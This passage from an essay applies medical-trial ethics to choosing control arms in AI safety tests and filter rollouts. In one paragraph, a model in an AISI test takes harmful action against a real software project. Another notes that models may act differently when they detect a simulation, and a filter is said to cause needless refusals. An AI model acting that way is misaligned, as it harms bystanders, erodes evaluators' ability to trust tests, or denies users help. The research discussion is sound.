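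London argues that people are owed the care their country could provide sustainably. Requiring the best care available anywhere would be unrealistic. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, for example, American patients were treated in intensive care units that hardly existed in West Africa, and no treatment plan for West Africa could be expected to match them. London also rejects using whatever care a country happens to provide, since a treatment may be missing because a government has neglected its people. London also discusses the philosopher Danielle Wenner, who puts more weight on producing knowledge that local decision-makers will act on, which could favour a comparison with current practice.

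The original control arm probably fell short of London's baseline. Guinea-Bissau's government had decided in 2024 to introduce the birth dose, which suggests it thought it could sustain the programme. Vaccines are difficult to deliver across the country, which is a reason to introduce the dose gradually, but that doesn't explain why a research team that could vaccinate 7,000 newborns couldn't vaccinate the other 7,000. The investigators' best answer is that vaccinating all of them would have left no comparison.

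### When the control arm is a copy of a model

Most of the AI tests described so far deprive nobody of protection. When Guo and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, another program played the user and received the harmful answers. Researchers can therefore run an undefended arm even if they are certain it will do worse, and choose their comparators on scientific grounds alone.

Some risk remains. Graders may have to read harmful answers, a published collection of those answers could help someone do harm, and someone could steal the weights of a helpful-only model. Researchers can manage these risks with ordinary precautions, whichever comparator they choose.

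The risk is greater when a model can act outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and the model took harmful action against a real software project. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The maintainers of such a project haven't agreed to be in an experiment and gain nothing directly from it, so the case for protecting them is at least as strong as for volunteers in a drug trial.

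Equipoise between the arms wouldn't protect these bystanders, because an arm with safeguards could also harm them. London's requirement that researchers remove every unnecessary risk is more relevant. Researchers usually want to know whether a model *attempts* an attack, so they can use a simulated internet, or a system that records each attempt and blocks it. A model may behave differently if it detects the simulation, which is a reason to make simulations more realistic before considering the real internet.

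### Withholding a safeguard from real users

A company that switches on a new filter for a random half of its users is running something much closer to a medical trial. The other half may get harmful answers, and some of those users may use the answers against other people. These potential victims haven't agreed to anything, not even the terms of service that users accept.

The Guinea-Bissau investigators' defence, that nobody gets less protection than before, is weaker for the company because the company decides what its standard protection is, while the vaccine researchers didn't set national policy. If the filter is finished and cheap to run, the company could give it to everyone, so London's baseline would probably require it to do so.

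There can still be equipoise about a filter's overall effect. GPT-oss-safeguard, for example, reduced harmful answers but made needless refusals far more common, and a refusal can hurt someone who urgently needs to know whether two medicines are safe together. If informed people disagree about whether a filter does more good than harm, a randomised comparison is defensible. The vaccine investigators argued similarly, but the filter's side effect is much better established than the one they suspected.

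The harm that such a trial allows can be estimated beforehand. Let *p*₁ be the rate of harmful answers without the filter and *p*₂ the rate with it, both small. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the trial has to be large enough that the unprotected arm produces about

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

more harmful answers than the protected one. If the filter halves the rate, this comes to about 24 extra harmful answers. The number is the same whether harm occurs once in a thousand conversations or once in a million, because a rarer harm requires a proportionally larger trial. At one in 100,000, each arm needs about 4.7 million conversations. A filter that removes only a tenth of the harm would need about 150 extra harmful answers to prove itself.

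A company might reasonably accept 24 extra insults to learn whether a filter works, but it could hardly accept 24 extra sets of usable instructions for a weapon. For harms of that kind, it should rely on offline tests.

Companies can also reduce the exposure. Many would introduce a filter gradually anyway, to catch faults before they affect everyone. If a company chooses at random who gets the filter first, the people still waiting serve as a control group, and nobody waits longer than the gradual introduction requires. The company can also use response-adaptive randomisation, in which each new participant is more likely to be assigned to the arm that has done better so far. Some ethicists object that this knowingly assigns some people to the arm that is doing worse. London replies that early results change some experts' minds but not all, so everyone still gets something that some informed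 experts would recommend.

The company also has an option that medicine lacks. It can switch the filter on for everyone, let the model write the reply it would have sent without the filter, and store that reply for grading instead of showing it. The company then learns part of what would have happened to a protected user without the filter, but not what the user would have asked next or done with the answer.

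### If experts already know the winner

Equipoise also matters when nobody is at risk, because we learn little from a comparison if everyone can predict the result. Freedman's second condition requires that a trial be able to change minds, and London uses the same idea against Fried's rule that a doctor may run a trial only when two treatments seem equally good. That rule would permit a trial even when strong evidence already shows that the treatments are equal, and the trial would only confirm what everyone knew.

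Disagreement among experts is a better guide to where a trial is useful, as a short calculation shows. Suppose half the experts are 95% sure that safeguard A is better than B, and the other half are 95% sure of the opposite. None of them is in Fried's state of balance. A new result changes each expert's odds by the rule

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if B is better than if A is. A's supporters start at odds of 19 to 1 for A. If the ratio is 100, their confidence in A falls to 16%, and nearly everyone now favours B. If it is only 5, they remain 79% sure of A and the dispute continues. A small or unfair test can therefore fail Freedman's second condition even when experts strongly disagree at the start.

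Suppose every expert is already 95% sure that a new safeguard is better than none. A result with a likelihood ratio of 100 in the safeguard's favour would raise their confidence to 99.9%, but would probably not change anyone's decision.

Many safety papers whose intervention beats only an undefended model are in roughly this position. Few experts would have doubted that TRAJSAFE would reduce harm in an undefended model. Its comparison with GPT-oss-safeguard was much harder to predict, especially for needless refusals. AxBench's comparison of sparse autoencoders with prompting also met the first condition, because researchers had real hopes for the autoencoders, but it met the second less well, since the dispute continued. Readers also learn little from a result if they can guess the winner from the sponsor's name, as they usually could in the antipsychotic trials.

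But researchers shouldn't assume that a safeguard will work better than none. One unlearning method, an instruction in the prompt, *increased* leakage on Kim and colleagues' indirect questions, and several published methods left the model practically unchanged. A team can find out how predictable its result is by asking experts to forecast it before the test, as happened in the Active Site biology trial.

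Experts may also agree that a safeguard will help but disagree about how much. TRAJSAFE removed far more harm from Llama-3.1-8B than from GPT-5-mini, so a developer needs to know which of the two is closer to its own model before paying for the monitor. If the safeguard is worth its cost only when its effect exceeds 20 points, the useful question is whether it does, and experts may be evenly divided on that.

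An undefended arm is therefore still worth including alongside a stronger comparator, as in the three-arm designs described earlier. It lets researchers measure the size of the effect and check whether the test could have revealed a failure, and it can expose side effects that nobody predicted.
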